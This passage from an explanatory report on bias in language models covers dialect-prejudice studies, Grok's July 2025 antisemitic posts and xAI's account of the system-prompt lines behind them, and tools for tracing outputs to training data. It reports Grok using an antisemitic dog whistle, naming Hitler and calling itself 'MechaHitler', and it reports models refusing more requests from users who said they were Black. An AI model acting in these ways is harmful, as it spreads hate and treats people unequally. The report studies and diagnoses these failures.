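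Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, reused the 2,019 pairs of tweets and had Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small GPT-4 model rate them from 1 to 5 on 12 traits. They measured the gap between dialects by dividing the average difference in ratings by the standard deviation of the differences. The gap in how articulate a text seemed was about 0.6 to 0.7, a medium-sized effect. Showing the models both versions side by side, as a recruiter might compare applicants, generally widened the gaps, by 52% on average for DeepSeek-V3.

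Naming the dialect in these side-by-side comparisons widened the gaps further for two of the models. Kondapally and colleagues say this contradicts Hofmann and colleagues' earlier finding that overt prejudice is milder. But Hofmann and colleagues had named African Americans, not their dialect. Post-training may have made models careful about the group's name but not about the dialect's name.

They also trained Llama to give both versions of a tweet the same ratings. This narrowed the gap for about half the traits when the model rated tweets separately, and had mixed effects when it compared them.

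A model can also respond differently depending on who the user appears to be. Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, found that two open models refused more requests when the user claimed to be Black. When the request was in African American English instead, the models refused almost none, but their answers were more negative, especially about politics and religion. The dialect prompts began "Yo, I'ma need some help wif this", which is close to parody, so the models may have been reacting to the joking tone.

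The problem extends beyond English and beyond dialect. *StereoTales* (2026) tested 23 models in 10 languages, and every model produced harmful stereotypes in open-ended writing. The stereotypes varied with the language of the prompt. None of these studies covers the leading models of late 2026.

### Grok's antisemitic posts

In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok used a known dog whistle in public replies on X. On 8 July, it said a woman in a screenshot was "Cindy Steinberg" and accused her of celebrating the deaths of white children in the Texas floods. According to CBS News, it added: "and that surname? Every damn time, as they say." Users pointed out that it had identified the wrong person.

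"Every damn time" is an ordinary phrase, but Nazis on X use it in response to a surname to claim that Jews are behind everything bad, as Gizmodo explained in a passage quoted by Gruber (2025). Blue Square Alliance, an anti-hate organisation, calls it a classic dog whistle. When users asked what it meant, Grok described a "pattern-noticing meme" about surnames such as Steinberg.

Grok soon went beyond coded prejudice to open prejudice. When asked which historical figure could best deal with the problem, it named Adolf Hitler. It also called itself "MechaHitler", as NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports.

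xAI later apologised and blamed a code update made at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes its explanation. The update had added outdated instructions to Grok and stayed live for 16 hours. xAI identified three harmful lines:

- One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct".
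- Another told it to reflect the "tone, context and language" of the post it was answering.
- The third told it to reply "just like a human" and be engaging.

xAI said these lines led Grok to put engagement ahead of its values and to reinforce hate speech already in a thread. NPR had pointed to a different instruction, added the weekend before, to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" if they were well substantiated. xAI removed that line on 8 July but did not list it among the three culprits. Both sets of instructions may have contributed.

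### What the instructions don't explain

None of these instructions mentions Jews, surnames or Hitler. They can explain why Grok became more willing to offend and to copy the tone of other users, but not how it connected "Steinberg" with Jews or "every damn time" with a conspiracy theory. Those associations must have come from training or from posts Grok read while answering.

Grok could have picked up much of this from other users' posts. CBS News reports that it seemed to be taking information from far-right troll accounts. Repeating "every damn time" required little knowledge if someone in the thread had already written it. Explaining the phrase required more, but the explanation could also have come from X.

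The timing suggests that the faulty update wasn't the only cause. Axios' *Musk breaks silence on Grok's Nazi bender* (2025) reports that on 5 July, two days before the update, Grok wrote that Jewish people "dominate leadership" in Hollywood studios. It also reports a claim by Aaron Reichlin-Melnick of the American Immigration Council that Grok had used "every damn time" hundreds of times. If many of those uses were antisemitic and came before July, they would suggest a learned habit. But the report gives no dates, and people often use the phrase innocently.

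Axios argued that Grok reflected the atmosphere of X because Musk had trained it on posts from there. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, concluded more cautiously that Grok's training, its instructions and the material it collected had probably all contributed.

xAI could separate these causes by running the same model with and without the three lines, and with and without access to other posts. If Grok could still explain the phrase with neither, it must have learned the code in training. xAI said it had experimented with the instructions, but its explanation mentions no test without the surrounding posts.

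### Why output doesn't identify its source

Even that test could not show which training pages Grok learned the code from. Grok might have learned it from antisemites or from articles exposing them, which may also be how GPT-3 learned the dog whistles it could define. News reports on the incident have added to the second kind of source by quoting Grok's posts and explaining the phrase.

Suppose the two sources seem equally likely at first. A model that learned the code from antisemites explains it correctly 90% of the time, and one that learned it from articles does so 80% of the time. After a correct explanation, the probability that the model learned it from antisemites is:

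0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8) = 53%

The explanation has hardly changed the odds. Unprompted hostile use of the code would be better evidence. If it happened 5% of the time with the first model and 1% with the second, one instance would raise the probability of the first model to 83%. But instructions to be offensive, or hostile posts in the thread, could make hostile use common in both models, and it would then again be weak evidence about training.

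Dialect prejudice has at least two possible sources. Hofmann and colleagues point to hostile text in web corpora, such as parodies of African American English, which would be a reason to remove more text. Haq and Saldías emphasise that filters remove too much genuine writing in the dialect, which would be a reason to remove less. They cite estimates that the dialect makes up only 0.007% to 0.18% of documents in major datasets.

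A shortage of text in African American English can't be the whole explanation, because larger models predicted the dialect better and yet were more prejudiced. But a model can learn a dialect's grammar from parodies, so better prediction doesn't prove that it has seen enough genuine writing. Both causes could contribute.

Post-training can add prejudice, so a bias in a released model doesn't have to come mainly from pretraining. Haq and Saldías cite evidence that reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during post-training, often give higher scores to more standard English than to African American English. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) studied a different problem, models' tendency to be swayed by cues in a prompt. In one family of models, post-training made the internal signal for this tendency three to five times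 stronger.

### Tracing output to an open corpus

When a model's training text is open, researchers can check what the model could have learned from it. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that searches the 4.6 trillion tokens used to train OLMo 2 32B, an open model, for exact matches with text in the model's answers, which takes about 4.5 seconds per answer. If that model used "every damn time" as a code, researchers could search its training text for the phrase and see whether it appeared in abuse, in articles about abuse or in ordinary complaints.

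The tool was designed to highlight long or unusual matches, not short phrases made of common words. It keeps one match for every 20 tokens in the answer, so an answer of 40 tokens would get only two. If a passage appears in more than ten places, the tool shows ten at random. To study the code, researchers would do better to search the corpus directly for the phrase near Jewish surnames and read a large sample. Liu and colleagues also warn that a match doesn't show that the document caused the output. Researchers studying dialect prejudice have no phrase to search for, since the output may be only "lazy" or a low rating.

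Statistical comparisons can detect such patterns. *How Far Can Bias Go?* (Thaler, Köksal and colleagues, 2024) compared how often men and women were mentioned with each of 220 occupations in the Dolma training dataset and in the output of OLMo 7B, a model trained on it. In Dolma, words for women were more common than words for men with only 28 of the occupations. The model's output had a similar pattern but mentioned women slightly less. Post-training made the balance more even, but stereotyped links between gender and occupation remained.

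Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, followed stereotypes through more than 780 saved stages of open models' training. They used pairs of sentences such as "Italy is known for being full of lazy people" and the same sentence with "diligent". For each pair, they used PMI, as in the audit of C4, to compare how closely the corpus linked the group with each word:

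difference = PMI(Italy, lazy) − PMI(Italy, diligent)

The larger this difference was in the corpus, the more the models tended to prefer the stereotyped sentence. This correlation was absent at the start of training, appeared within the first 2,000 steps and largely survived post-training. In the smallest OLMo 2 model, bias rose most sharply in the first 7% of pretraining.

This is better evidence of a link with pretraining text than output alone. But the models had at most 13 billion parameters, and the tests mostly named groups openly instead of using codes or dialect. The effect of removing a source also depended on the test. When Reddit was left out of Dolma, gender bias fell on both tests that Yahia and colleagues used, but the racial bias scores on the two tests moved in opposite directions.
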